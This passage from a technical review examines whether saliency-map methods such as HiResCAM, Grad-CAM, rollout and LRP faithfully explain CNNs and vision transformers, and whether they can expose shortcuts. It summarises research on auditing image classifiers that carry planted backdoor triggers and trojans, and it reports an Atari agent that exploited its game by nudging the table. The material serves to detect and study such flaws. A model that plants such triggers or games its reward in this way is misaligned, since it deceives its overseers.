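These errors matter because of how cosine similarity is calculated. For maps whose pixels are either on or off, it equals the overlap divided by the square root of the product of the two areas. If a network recognises a triangle by one corner that makes up a quarter of the shape, a perfectly faithful map highlights only that corner and scores 0.5. A map that covers the whole triangle plus an equal area of background scores 0.71. These objections cast more doubt on the ranking of the better metrics than on the verdict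 on Average Drop, which also follows from the formula and the FunnyBirds test. Placing the same shape on many backgrounds and recording how much the class scores vary would test the assumption directly.

### Birds, grids and planted clues

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does not need that assumption. It uses computer-drawn birds made of separate parts. To find out how much a network relies on the beak, a program removes the beak and measures the change in the network's output, so the answer comes from the network being tested. The edited image is a clean picture of a bird without a beak, which largely avoids the fill-in problem.

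The FunnyBirds score averages three measures. Completeness is how well a map captures the parts the network needs. Correctness is the correlation between the importance a map gives each part and how much the output changes when that part is removed. Contrastivity is whether the map highlights the right parts when the target class changes. The score can't check detail finer than a part. Redundant parts also remain a problem, since removing the beak doesn't change the output if the network can recognize the bird from the tail alone.

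The grid pointing game (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) is the older grid test that Rao and colleagues improved by disconnecting the quarters. Its answer key has the same weakness as the one for the shapes, because the network may use another photograph in the grid.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) reassigned image labels so that the original content no longer predicted them well, then added alterations to the images that did predict the new labels. A network that reaches high accuracy on this data must use the alterations, so a map that misses them is wrong. A highlight elsewhere isn't necessarily wrong, because the network may use other things too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network exposes false highlights but not omissions, so a method should be tested both ways.

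### Cai's benchmark on twelve networks

Cai ran one of the largest comparisons that include HiResCAM, testing eight CNNs and four Swin Transformers on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The six metrics were Average Drop, coherency, complexity, ADCC, how often the masked image raised the probability, and how far the probability fell when the image was masked with the reverse of the map. He left out methods without gradients because they take too long to run. Score-CAM would have needed over 32 hours on ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM.

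HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce identical maps at the layer before a pooled head, so they can differ only at other layers. For most of the CNNs, Cai also used the last convolutional layer, which comes before the final normalisation and ReLU. VGG-16 has no pooled head, so the two methods differ on it anyway. Its figures come from the layer before the pooling step that leaves a 7 by 7 grid. Each pair in the table gives the HiResCAM percentage first and the Grad-CAM percentage second.

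| Network | Complexity (average map value) | Average Drop (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37.04 / 38.36 | 21.47 / 20.03 | 77.12 / 76.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.21 / 36.36 | 18.00 / 16.91 | 78.74 / 78.53 |
| ResNet-101 | 37.78 / 38.97 | 15.45 / 14.59 | 78.14 / 77.78 |
| ResNet-152 | 37.78 / 38.86 | 15.02 / 14.11 | 78.31 / 78.03 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 40.03 / 40.75 | 14.60 / 13.69 | 77.33 / 77.21 |
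| MobileNet-V2 | 44.19 / 42.15 | 15.90 / 16.97 | 74.85 / 75.83 |
| VGG-16 | 27.90 / 30.06 | 25.07 / 22.67 | 78.39 / 78.14 |

Grad-CAM has the better Average Drop on six of the seven networks, and HiResCAM has the better ADCC on the same six. Both results are reversed on MobileNet-V2. In every row, the method with the brighter map has the better Average Drop and the other has the better ADCC. The brighter map also scores better on both of the additional masking measures in every row. We would expect this from their formulas, since a brighter map keeps more of the image and its reverse removes more.

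Another of Cai's experiments supports this. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, he replaced the raw class score with the score plus the logarithm of the probability. The average map value rose from 27.58 to 38.68, and the Average Drop improved from 30.20 to 18.71. But brightness isn't the only influence on Average Drop. The map of the probability alone was slightly brighter than the map of the raw score, at 28.87, but its Average Drop was worse, at 32.55.

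The results for the four Swin Transformers are an even clearer warning. At an earlier layer in their last block, Grad-CAM had a better Average Drop than HiResCAM on all four, again with brighter maps, but both methods did worse than a control that gave every channel a random weight. On Swin-T, the smallest, the ADCC was 24.62 for HiResCAM, 28.99 for Grad-CAM and 46.54 for random weights.

These metrics can't show which method is more faithful. They mask pixels, while the proof for HiResCAM concerns cells of the feature map, and their rankings depend on the size of the map. Cai's benchmark also has no network with a linear head, the one case where the two maps can differ and we know which is right. Running the metrics on such a network would be a good test of them, because ranking Grad-CAM higher there would be an error.

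Cai warns that his metrics can mislead, and he considers agreement with "human logic" more reliable. But such agreement measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness. One of his examples suggests a better check. For his photograph of the cat and the dog, he also generated maps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that ResNet-18 ranked as the least likely of all 1,000 classes. Grad-CAM highlighted essentially nothing, while LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ still highlighted the animals, probably because both discard negative gradients. A single photograph can't rank the methods, but anyone can repeat this check on their own network without knowing which pixels it used.

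## Do these maps work on vision transformers?

Software can draw Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for a vision transformer with one small change, but HiResCAM's guarantee holds only for some designs. Even in those designs, HiResCAM divides the class score among tokens, and a token may hold information from anywhere in the image.

### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. ViT-B/16, a widely used model, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and turns them into tokens of 768 numbers each. It also adds a position code to each token to record where the patch came from. Many ViTs have an extra token, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. The head computes the class scores from this token.

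The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in ViT-B/16. Each block has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and then a small fully connected network, which processes each token on its own. Skip connections add each step's input to its output.

For the attention step, the model computes three vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $t$, it compares that token's query with every token's key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

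$$\ell_{t,i}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{e^{\ell_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_{t,j}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Token $t$ then receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_i a_{t,i}v_i$. The model runs several of these calculations in parallel and combines the results. A single attention step can carry information from any patch to any other, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring cells.

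To make a CAM-type map, software drops the class token and arranges the patch tokens in a grid according to their patches' positions in the image. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a software tutorial, gives an example with one class token and 144 patch tokens, which form a 12 by 12 grid. Each of the about 768 channels then gives a feature map, and the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM formulas apply as before, with one patch token per cell.

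### Models that average their patch tokens

Some transformers, such as Swin, have no class token. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring tokens as it goes, then averages the remaining 7 by 7 tokens and applies one linear layer. Because this is a pooled head, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map, which splits the class score exactly among the 49 tokens.

The choice of layer matters here even more than in a CNN. Swin applies layer normalisation just before the averaging, which shifts and rescales each token so that its numbers have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The *cam visualization* documentation for the MMPretrain software library suggests taking Swin's map from the output of this step, where the exact split holds. If you take it from the input instead, HiResCAM gives zero at every cell.

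The reason is that doubling every number in a token doesn't change the normalised token, so the score doesn't change either. Multiplying the token's activations by a factor $r$ therefore has no effect, and the chain rule gives

$$\sum_f g_{f,i}A_{f,i}=\frac{d}{dr}\,s(rA_i)\Big|_{r=1}=0$$

The left side is the HiResCAM value. A simple example uses division by the token's length instead of layer normalisation. The token (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). With weights of 5 and 0, it adds 3 to the score. But the gradient at the original token is (0.64, −0.48), and multiplying each component by the token's matching component gives 1.92 and −1.92, which sum to zero. In practice, the map would contain tiny nonzero values, partly from rounding, and rescaling could turn them into a convincing heatmap. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over tokens first, so its values don't cancel in this way,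 but they aren't contributions at that layer either.

### Models that read a class token

ViT-B/16 computes its scores from the class token that the last block outputs. It doesn't use the patch tokens from that output, so their gradients are zero and a map made from them is blank. The usual fix is to make the map from the normalised tokens that enter the last attention step. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) did this for ViT-B/16 in a benchmark of 13 saliency methods on eight networks.

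This makes the last attention step part of the head, and HiResCAM's exact split is lost. To see why, suppose everything after that step is linear, and ignore constants and the class token's attention to itself. Let $a_i$ be the class token's attention weight for patch token $i$, $\ell_i$ the number from which the model computed that weight, and $c_i$ the amount that token's value would add to the class score at an attention weight of 1. The score is

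$$s=s_0+\sum_i a_i c_i$$

where $s_0$ comes from what the class token already held. Differentiating and multiplying by the activations gives

$$M^{\text{HiResCAM}}_i=a_ic_i+a_i\,\ell_i\Big(c_i-\sum_j a_jc_j\Big)$$

The first term is the token's share of the score. The second appears because changing the token also changes how much attention it gets.

Suppose two patch tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, from $\ell_1=1.10$ and $\ell_2=0$, with $c_1=4$, $c_2=8$ and $s_0=0$. Their shares are 3 and 2, so the score is 5. HiResCAM gives them 2.18 and 2, which add up to 4.18 rather than 5.

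The true shares can mislead too. If you block attention to the first token, the second gets all of it and the score rises from 5 to 8, even though the first token had the larger share. If you set the first token to zeros instead, it takes half of the attention and the score falls to 4. The effect of removing a token therefore depends on how you remove it, which isn't the case with a linear head.

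The map also leaves out $s_0$. In ViT-B/16, the class token has collected information from the patches in eleven earlier blocks, and a skip connection carries that information past the last attention step. If the model recognised a horse in block eight, a map from the last block may not show the evidence.

### Where a token's information comes from

After several attention steps, a token over one part of the picture can hold information from any other part. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared tokens from late layers with the image patches at every position. In ViTs with a class token, a patch token was usually most similar to the patch at its own position. This link was much weaker in ViTs trained with averaging. Averaging allows an exact split among tokens, but a token's position may then be a less reliable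 guide to which part of the image its information came from.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in DINOv2, a large ViT trained without labels, had unusually large values, mostly over uniform background. These tokens held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens, and more about the whole image. The model was apparently using redundant patches to store this global information. When the researchers trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches.

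The token for a patch of empty sky could therefore raise the "horse" score because it carries information about the horse. A map that highlighted the sky would correctly show which token raised the score, but it would mislead readers about which part of the image mattered. Overlapping receptive fields cause the same problem in a CNN, although each cell in a CNN's feature map usually depends most on the pixels near it.

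Mixing may also explain why Grad-CAM fails to find objects in EfficientViT, a model whose form of attention takes less computation. Nishankar and colleagues checked whether the brightest point of each map fell inside a box around the object, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50, 0.93 on ViT-B/16 and 1.00 on Swin-B, but only 0.55 on the larger of two EfficientViTs. A random point would score about 0.61 because the boxes are large, so even the high scores are a weak result. A month later, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) attributed the failure to the lack of a final grid of features. But in the earlier benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues had found a 7 by 7 grid in that model, the same size as Swin's. They had also found, on 20 images, that activity varied much less from cell to cell than in Swin, which fits the idea that every token holds information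 from the whole image. If so, Grad-CAM may correctly show which tokens the model used and still miss the object's position.

### Why attention weights are not contributions

Attention weights alone don't show how much each patch contributed to a class score. You can put the class token's weights from the last block on the grid to see which patches got the most attention, but each weight leaves out the value it multiplies. In the example with two tokens, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, while the shares are 3 and 2. If $c_1$ were 0 and $c_2$ were 20, the whole score would come from the token with the smaller weight. The weights are also the same for every class, so they can't explain why a model answered "horse" rather than "dog".

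Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), combines the weights of all blocks. With $A_L$ as the matrix of attention weights in block $L$, averaged over the parallel calculations, it computes

$$R_L=\tfrac12\,(A_L+I)\,R_{L-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection, and the class token's row of the final matrix gives the map. Rollout accounts for what the class token collected in earlier blocks, but it always weights the skip connection and the attention step equally, and it ignores the values and the fully connected networks.

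Rollout also tends to spread the map out. Over twelve blocks, the path that uses only skip connections gets a weight of 1/2¹², or 1/4,096, so almost all the weight passes through at least one attention matrix. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16 when they slightly altered the image. But its maps were nearly flat, and their brightest point fell inside the object's box 64% of the time, barely more often than a random point. Cheng et al. (2025) show examples in which neither raw attention nor rollout distinguishes between target classes.

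Gradients can make attention maps specific to a class. *LeGrad*, by Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), uses the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights as the map and combines it across layers. In the two-token example, that gradient is 4 for the first token and 8 for the second, even though the first token has the larger attention weight. Like other gradients, it measures how sensitive the output is to each weight, not how much each weight contributes to the output.

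### Passing relevance through attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined attention gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation. For each block, they multiply the relevance $R$ of every attention weight by the gradient $\nabla A$ of the class score with respect to it, and replace negative products with zero. They then average over the parallel calculations:

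$$\bar A=I+\operatorname{mean}\big[\max(0,\;\nabla A\odot R)\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The method then multiplies the matrices of all the blocks, much as rollout does. The result differs by class, but it drops evidence against the class, and its values don't add up to the class score.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) aims to keep the total relevance constant by using a separate rule for each operation inside a block. Where the model multiplies attention weights by values, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two. It uses a straight-line approximation for the softmax, the step that makes the attention weights add up to 1.

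In the two-token example, the values get relevance of 1.5 and 1, and the attention weights get the other 2.5. The softmax rule then passes on $\ell_i(R_i-a_i\sum_jR_j)$, which is −0.41 for the first token and 0 for the second. The total falls from 5 to 2.09 because a constant term in the approximation absorbs the rest. Nishankar and colleagues report a similar loss in the HiLRP paper, where the softmax rule kept only 29% of the relevance in their tests. Their own method kept 82% by treating the attention weights as fixed and sending all the relevance through the values. In the example, it gives the shares of 3 and 2. They were testing a rival to their own method, and they acknowledge that the AttnLRP rule located objects better on ViT-B.

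A map that treats attention weights as fixed shows what each token contributed but not why it got so much attention. If a bridle in one patch caused the model to attend to the horse's head in another, the map attributes the effect entirely to the head.

The normalisation problem needs a correction as well. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) prunes and rescales parts of the backward pass so that gradient-based maps account for the output properly, without changing the model's predictions. For the token (3, 4), a correction of this kind could treat the length of 5 as a constant in the backward pass. The gradient then becomes (1, 0) and the token gets 3, which is exactly what it added. HiLRP treats layer normalisation the same way. Nishankar and colleagues warn that if the software misses one such step, the relevance of each token sums to zero without any error message.

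The same correction matters for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. The score depends on the angle between an image vector and a text vector, so the length of the image vector has no effect. Gradient times activation at the image vector therefore sums to zero unless the software treats that length as a constant. Eshghi and colleagues add that a map for CLIP depends on the caption's wording, so a user should report the caption with the map.

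### Tests on real transformers

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in the most direct comparison on a transformer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested seven methods on a classifier for breast MRI scans, in which a ViT processes each slice and a second transformer combines the slices. The researchers ran deletion and insertion tests on whole patches, in steps of 5%. They removed patches in several ways, including painting them black and blocking all attention to them.

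| Order of patches | Deletion, black (lower is better) | Deletion, blocked attention (lower is better) | Insertion, blocked attention (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

Gradient Attention Rollout is rollout with attention weighted by gradients. With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as random order, probably because the altered scans were so unlike the training data. With blocked attention, HiResCAM clearly beat random order but not Grad-CAM, and their 95% confidence intervals for deletion don't overlap. Plain attention rollout, which ignores the class, scored 0.413 on deletion, about the same as HiResCAM.

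This result shows that HiResCAM's advantage can't be assumed for a ViT whose tokens still have to pass through attention and a second transformer. It doesn't contradict the proof for linear heads, which doesn't cover such a model. Grad-CAM may do better because its averaging smooths noisy gradients. But the evidence comes from one task with 116 test samples, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time. The order also reversed when the researchers used absolute gradients and averaged each method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose to 0.475, while HiResCAM's barely changed, at 0.421.

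Grad-CAM also does poorly on models that use class tokens. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) tested CAM methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM's Average Drop, where lower is better, was 15.3% for three CNNs with pooled heads and 78.5% for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. The brightness of the maps can't explain the gap, because the average map value was 0.25 for the CNNs and 0.23 for the ViTs. LayerCAM, the tested method most similar to HiResCAM, did even worse on the ViTs, with a drop of 94.7%.

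The paper's own method, DD-CAM, sets groups of patch tokens to zero before the last block and discards a group if the predicted class stays the same. It stops when removing any one of the remaining tokens would change the prediction. The drop with its maps was 8.3%. The remaining tokens are enough for the prediction, but a different set might be enough too. A zeroed token can also still take attention away from others.

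*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed all 196 patches one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and scored each method by the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269, LRP 0.340 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.382. On a task with two PASCAL VOC classes, rollout scored only 0.148, while LRP scored 0.403 and BiCAM 0.463. Rollout's weakness there makes sense, since a map that ignores the class can't distinguish evidence for one object from evidence for another.

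Vision-language models, which write text about a picture, have no single class score. *Saliency-R1* (2026) therefore measured how likely Qwen2.5-VL-3B was to give its original response after pixels were removed or restored. It compared its own method with CAM, Grad-CAM, raw attention, rollout, AttnLRP and TAM on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. On COCO captions, the new method's deletion score beat the next best by 5.46% with 5% of the pixels removed and by 2.57% with 30% removed. The paper did not test HiResCAM. As with DD-CAM and BiCAM, the winning method's developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would carry more weight.

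Some tests can't rank the methods. Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness correlation, which hides random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls most when the hidden pixels have high map values. Every method scored between −0.072 and 0.085 on every network, and they found no difference between methods in a statistical test. They hid 224 pixels at a time, which is less than half a percent of the image, so the output probably barely changed whichever pixels they hid.

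### A transformer built for reading patch by patch

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* changes the model instead of the map. Its Hindered Transformer, or HiT, has no attention between patches. In each block, the class token collects information from the patch tokens through attention, and the fully connected network processes only the patch tokens. The class token never passes through that network, so its final value is a plain sum over blocks and patches:

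$$z=z_0+\sum_l\sum_i u_{l,i}$$

Here $z_0$ is the class token's starting value and $u_{l,i}$ is what patch $i$ added in block $l$. HiT spreads $z_0$ and the other constants evenly over the patches. Applying the linear classifier to each term gives that patch's share of the class score, much as in CAM. The map includes every block, so it keeps what was added to the class token in early blocks. On the four datasets tested for this, the last blocks contributed most.

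On ImageNet, the base-sized HiT classified 75.0% of images correctly, compared with 83.6% for DeiT3-B, an ordinary ViT whose training recipe HiT largely followed. HiT's error rate was therefore about half again as high, at 25.0% rather than 16.4%. The smaller HiT scored 71.4%, compared with 81.4% for the smaller DeiT3. The paper calls the loss reasonable, but that is hard to accept for a medical model unless the maps help people catch serious mistakes they would otherwise miss.

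Even these figures depend on HiT averaging 2 by 2 groups of tokens partway through. Without this step, the base model's accuracy falls to 71.5%, but each averaged token covers several patches, and the map has to divide that token's share equally among them. Replacing the averaging with a 3 by 3 convolution raised the accuracy of another version from 65.6% to 75.9%, but mixed neighbouring tokens and so undermined the exact split.

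HiT can also be used to check other methods, because its shares are known. In an insertion test on ImageNet that started from a blank picture, HiT's maps scored 0.57, Grad-CAM's 0.49 and rollout's 0.40. Comparing the Grad-CAM and rollout maps directly with the known shares would have been more informative, because the result wouldn't depend on how the model handles half-blank pictures.

HiT still uses a softmax, so blocking one patch changes the attention that all the others get. A patch's share is therefore what it contributed to the class token, not how much the score would fall without it.

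## Can a saliency map reveal that a model relies on the wrong thing?

A saliency map can reveal a shortcut if the shortcut is visible, appears in the images someone inspects, and looks odd enough for that person to test it. Researchers have found real shortcuts this way, including the copyright tag on the horse photographs. But when researchers planted flaws in networks, the maps were poor at alerting people who didn't already suspect the flaw. The main experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used CNNs, mostly ResNet-50, and none lists HiResCAM among its methods.

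### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether an engineer could discover a shortcut she had no reason to expect. They took hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs, added a cue to the training images of one class, and trained networks on them. For example, they put the hospital tag "MGH" on the hand radiographs of children who had not reached puberty. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

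Training on a cue doesn't guarantee that a network uses it, so they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but no CAM-type method. They compared maps using SSIM, the similarity measure from the 2018 randomisation tests. The table gives their results for the tag on hand radiographs.

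| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed against normal network, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row suggests that the maps can confirm a suspicion that a network relies on the tag, since they roughly matched the tag when the network used it. But the scores in the second row are not much lower, although those networks hardly responded to the tag. With dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that a sound model relies on it.

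SSIM makes these figures hard to interpret. A map of the tag alone is blank almost everywhere, and two blank windows count as a perfect match. If the tag touched 5% of the windows, a blank heatmap would score about 0.95 under the standard formula, higher than any score in the table. Some of the similarity in the first two rows may therefore come from blank areas outside the tag.

The third row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. The similarity is in fact low for three of the methods, but gradient maps are noisy, so maps from two normal networks might differ just as much. A low score can't be taken as a warning without that comparison, which the table doesn't include.

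All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not which property of that region mattered. If the heatmap highlights the background, the network may have responded to the grass, the color or the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation.

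### Twenty-four altered networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, did include the missing comparison between normal networks. They trained 12 ordinary ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting point, and collected 24 altered ones. For each image, they computed

$$\text{anomaly score}=\frac{\text{average distance from the altered network's map to the normal networks' maps}}{\text{average distance between the normal networks' maps}}$$

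The distance measured visual similarity in a way that agrees fairly well with human judgement. They averaged the score over 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs and counted a method as detecting an altered network if that network's average was higher than those of all 12 normal networks. A thirteenth normal network would score higher than the other 12 by chance about one time in 13.

Denain and Steinhardt's tests included Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which detected the same number of networks in every category. They did not test HiResCAM, but because a ResNet-50 has a pooled head, HiResCAM's results would be the same as Grad-CAM's if they took the maps just before the pooling.

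| Alteration | Networks | Grad-CAM detected | Guided Backpropagation detected | Integrated Gradients detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on very noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on images with altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to resist adversarial changes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Hidden trigger (backdoor) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Class number printed in the corner | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
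| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three alterations usually lower a network's accuracy on ordinary images, so a normal accuracy test would reveal most of them anyway. Grad-CAM detected only four of the other 14 networks, for which a map would be more useful.

Denain and Steinhardt consider their tests easy, which makes the maps' failures more significant. Half of the backdoored networks had learned from data in which 30% to 50% of the images were poisoned. But the 50 photographs did not contain the triggers or the printed numbers. A backdoored network may process a clean photograph normally, and a faithful map would then look normal too. The test therefore shows that the maps are poor at detecting faulty networks, but not that they are unfaithful.

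They also tested whether the anomaly score was higher for images on which the network behaved unusually, by measuring how often one of 40 unusual images outscored one of 40 ordinary ones. Chance would give 50%, and results between 40% and 60% are indistinguishable from chance. With Grad-CAM, the rate was 95% to 99% for the backdoors but only 53% to 55% for the printed class numbers.

The backdoors were easier to detect because a trigger changes the altered network's prediction, and the maps explained whichever class each network predicted. The altered network's map therefore explains a different class from the normal networks' maps, so it would probably look different even if the method never highlighted the trigger. A user could also notice the problem from the wrong label, without any map. A printed number that matches the picture usually leaves the prediction unchanged, so a user can see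 the difference only in the map.

Denain and Steinhardt were surprised that the scores did not improve when more of the training images carried a number. With numbers on every training image, Integrated Gradients fell to 42%. This may be because such a network relies on the number, so it also behaves abnormally on ordinary images, which lack one. Comparing the two groups would then no longer be meaningful.

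### Planted triggers and an edge detector

The task is easier for an engineer who already has an image containing the trigger, because the map only needs to point to it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this with trojans, which are hidden rules that connect a trigger to a chosen answer. One rule was that a smiley emoji on any picture meant "bullfrog", and another was that a green star on a wallet meant "orangutan".

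Casper and colleagues planted each of these triggers by pasting a 64 by 64 pixel patch into one in every 3,000 training images and changing the label. The four patch triggers worked on 92% to 98% of new images. They then made maps for 100 images with triggers, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true location. For comparison, they ran a simple edge detector.

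They report testing 16 attribution methods but name only 15. Guided Grad-CAM is the only CAM-type method named, so the experiment gives no result for plain Grad-CAM or HiResCAM. Only Occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. Plain gradients and four other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not.

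Occlusion suits this test well because covering a compact patch removes the whole trigger at once. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to do worse with very small or very large features, and with sets of features that work together.

Some correct maps also get a lower correlation, for example if the network recognised the smiley from only part of it. The green star is a harder case because it works only on wallets. The network has to recognise the wallet too, so a faithful map should highlight both, but the answer key includes only the star.

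Researchers disagree about how bad the results are. Casper and colleagues see few signs of success, while Denain and Steinhardt, in a later revision of their paper, say the same experiment showed that most methods could approximately locate the trigger. Both descriptions can be true, because a map may help someone who has the right image yet add little to what they could learn from an edge detector or a careful look at the picture.

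More basically, a saliency map can't highlight a trigger that is absent from the image. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested seven methods that generate new images to provoke a chosen output, without needing an example of the trigger. They found these methods more promising, though still far from reliable.

### Why heatmaps did expose the copyright tag

The horse photographs met conditions that the planted-flaw tests often did not. The tag was visible, always looked similar, and was common enough to appear in an ordinary sample of the data. Lapuschkin and colleagues also had the CNN's heatmap for comparison.

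Their clustering program made the search less dependent on luck. It grouped the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses and found four strategies. One used the horse and rider, another used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used the tag, one in portrait-format pictures and the other in landscape-format ones. A person looking through thousands of heatmaps might dismiss one bright corner as an accident, but would be less likely to dismiss a cluster of them.

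The same researchers found another unexpected strategy in a network that played the Atari game Pinball. Late in training, its heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the network nudging the table to keep the ball rolling over a switch, without using the flippers at all. Nobody had planted this behaviour or told them to look for it.

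These cases show that heatmaps can lead people to flaws they didn't suspect. But the researchers chose to report these successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often a heatmap leads nowhere or how many flaws people still miss. The researchers overlooked the padding shortcut for aeroplanes, for example, when they inspected the heatmaps by eye.

### An impossibility theorem for attributions

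Finding a shortcut often comes down to a question about a changed image, such as whether the answer would be different without the tag. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods can't reliably answer such questions from the attributions alone. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its values add up to the change in output from a baseline, as with Integrated Gradients. (The baseline output can be an average over many inputs.)
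- A method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. When the output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients is linear as well as complete. So is SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. A black baseline image usually meets the baseline requirement. Second, the possible models must include piecewise linear functions that behave in any chosen way near the current value and differently further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

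Suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Under these conditions, every rule that relies only on the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance when it has the second. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so no rule can guarantee better than a coin toss.

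One feature is enough to see why. Let its current value be 2 and its baseline 0, and take two models:

$$f(t)=t,\qquad\qquad g(t)=\begin{cases}3t & \text{if } t\le 1\\ 4-t & \text{if } t>1\end{cases}$$

Both models output 2 at the feature's current value and 0 at the baseline, so every complete method assigns the feature an attribution of 2. But increasing the feature slightly from its current value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Completeness depends on the difference in output between the baseline and the current value, while the user wants to know how the output changes near the current value.

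This is a worst-case result, and attributions may be more reliable on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the true direction in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and tested whether attributions could predict how the output responded when a single pixel changed by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which the theorem doesn't cover, did no better on images.

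The image experiment is weak evidence about visible shortcuts, because slightly changing one pixel hardly affects most classifiers, while removing a copyright tag changes hundreds of pixels at once. But the theorem also extends to groups of features, so it does apply to questions about tags.

### The theorem and HiResCAM

HiResCAM is exact for cells under a linear head, and the theorem doesn't contradict this. If we treat the activations as the features and the head as the model, the theorem's second condition fails, because a linear head behaves the same way across all ranges of values. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods correctly describe linear models.

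A HiResCAM map doesn't reliably show how changing the image would affect the score, because the change passes through the convolutional layers first. The theorem doesn't formally cover HiResCAM here either, since HiResCAM has no complete set of values for the pixels, but the same kind of example works. Suppose a network has one cell, its head has a weight of 1, and the cell's activation depends on a pixel through $f$. A second network is the same but uses $g$ instead. At a pixel value of 2, the activations and HiResCAM maps of both networks have a value of 2, but brightening the pixel raises one network's score and lowers the other's.

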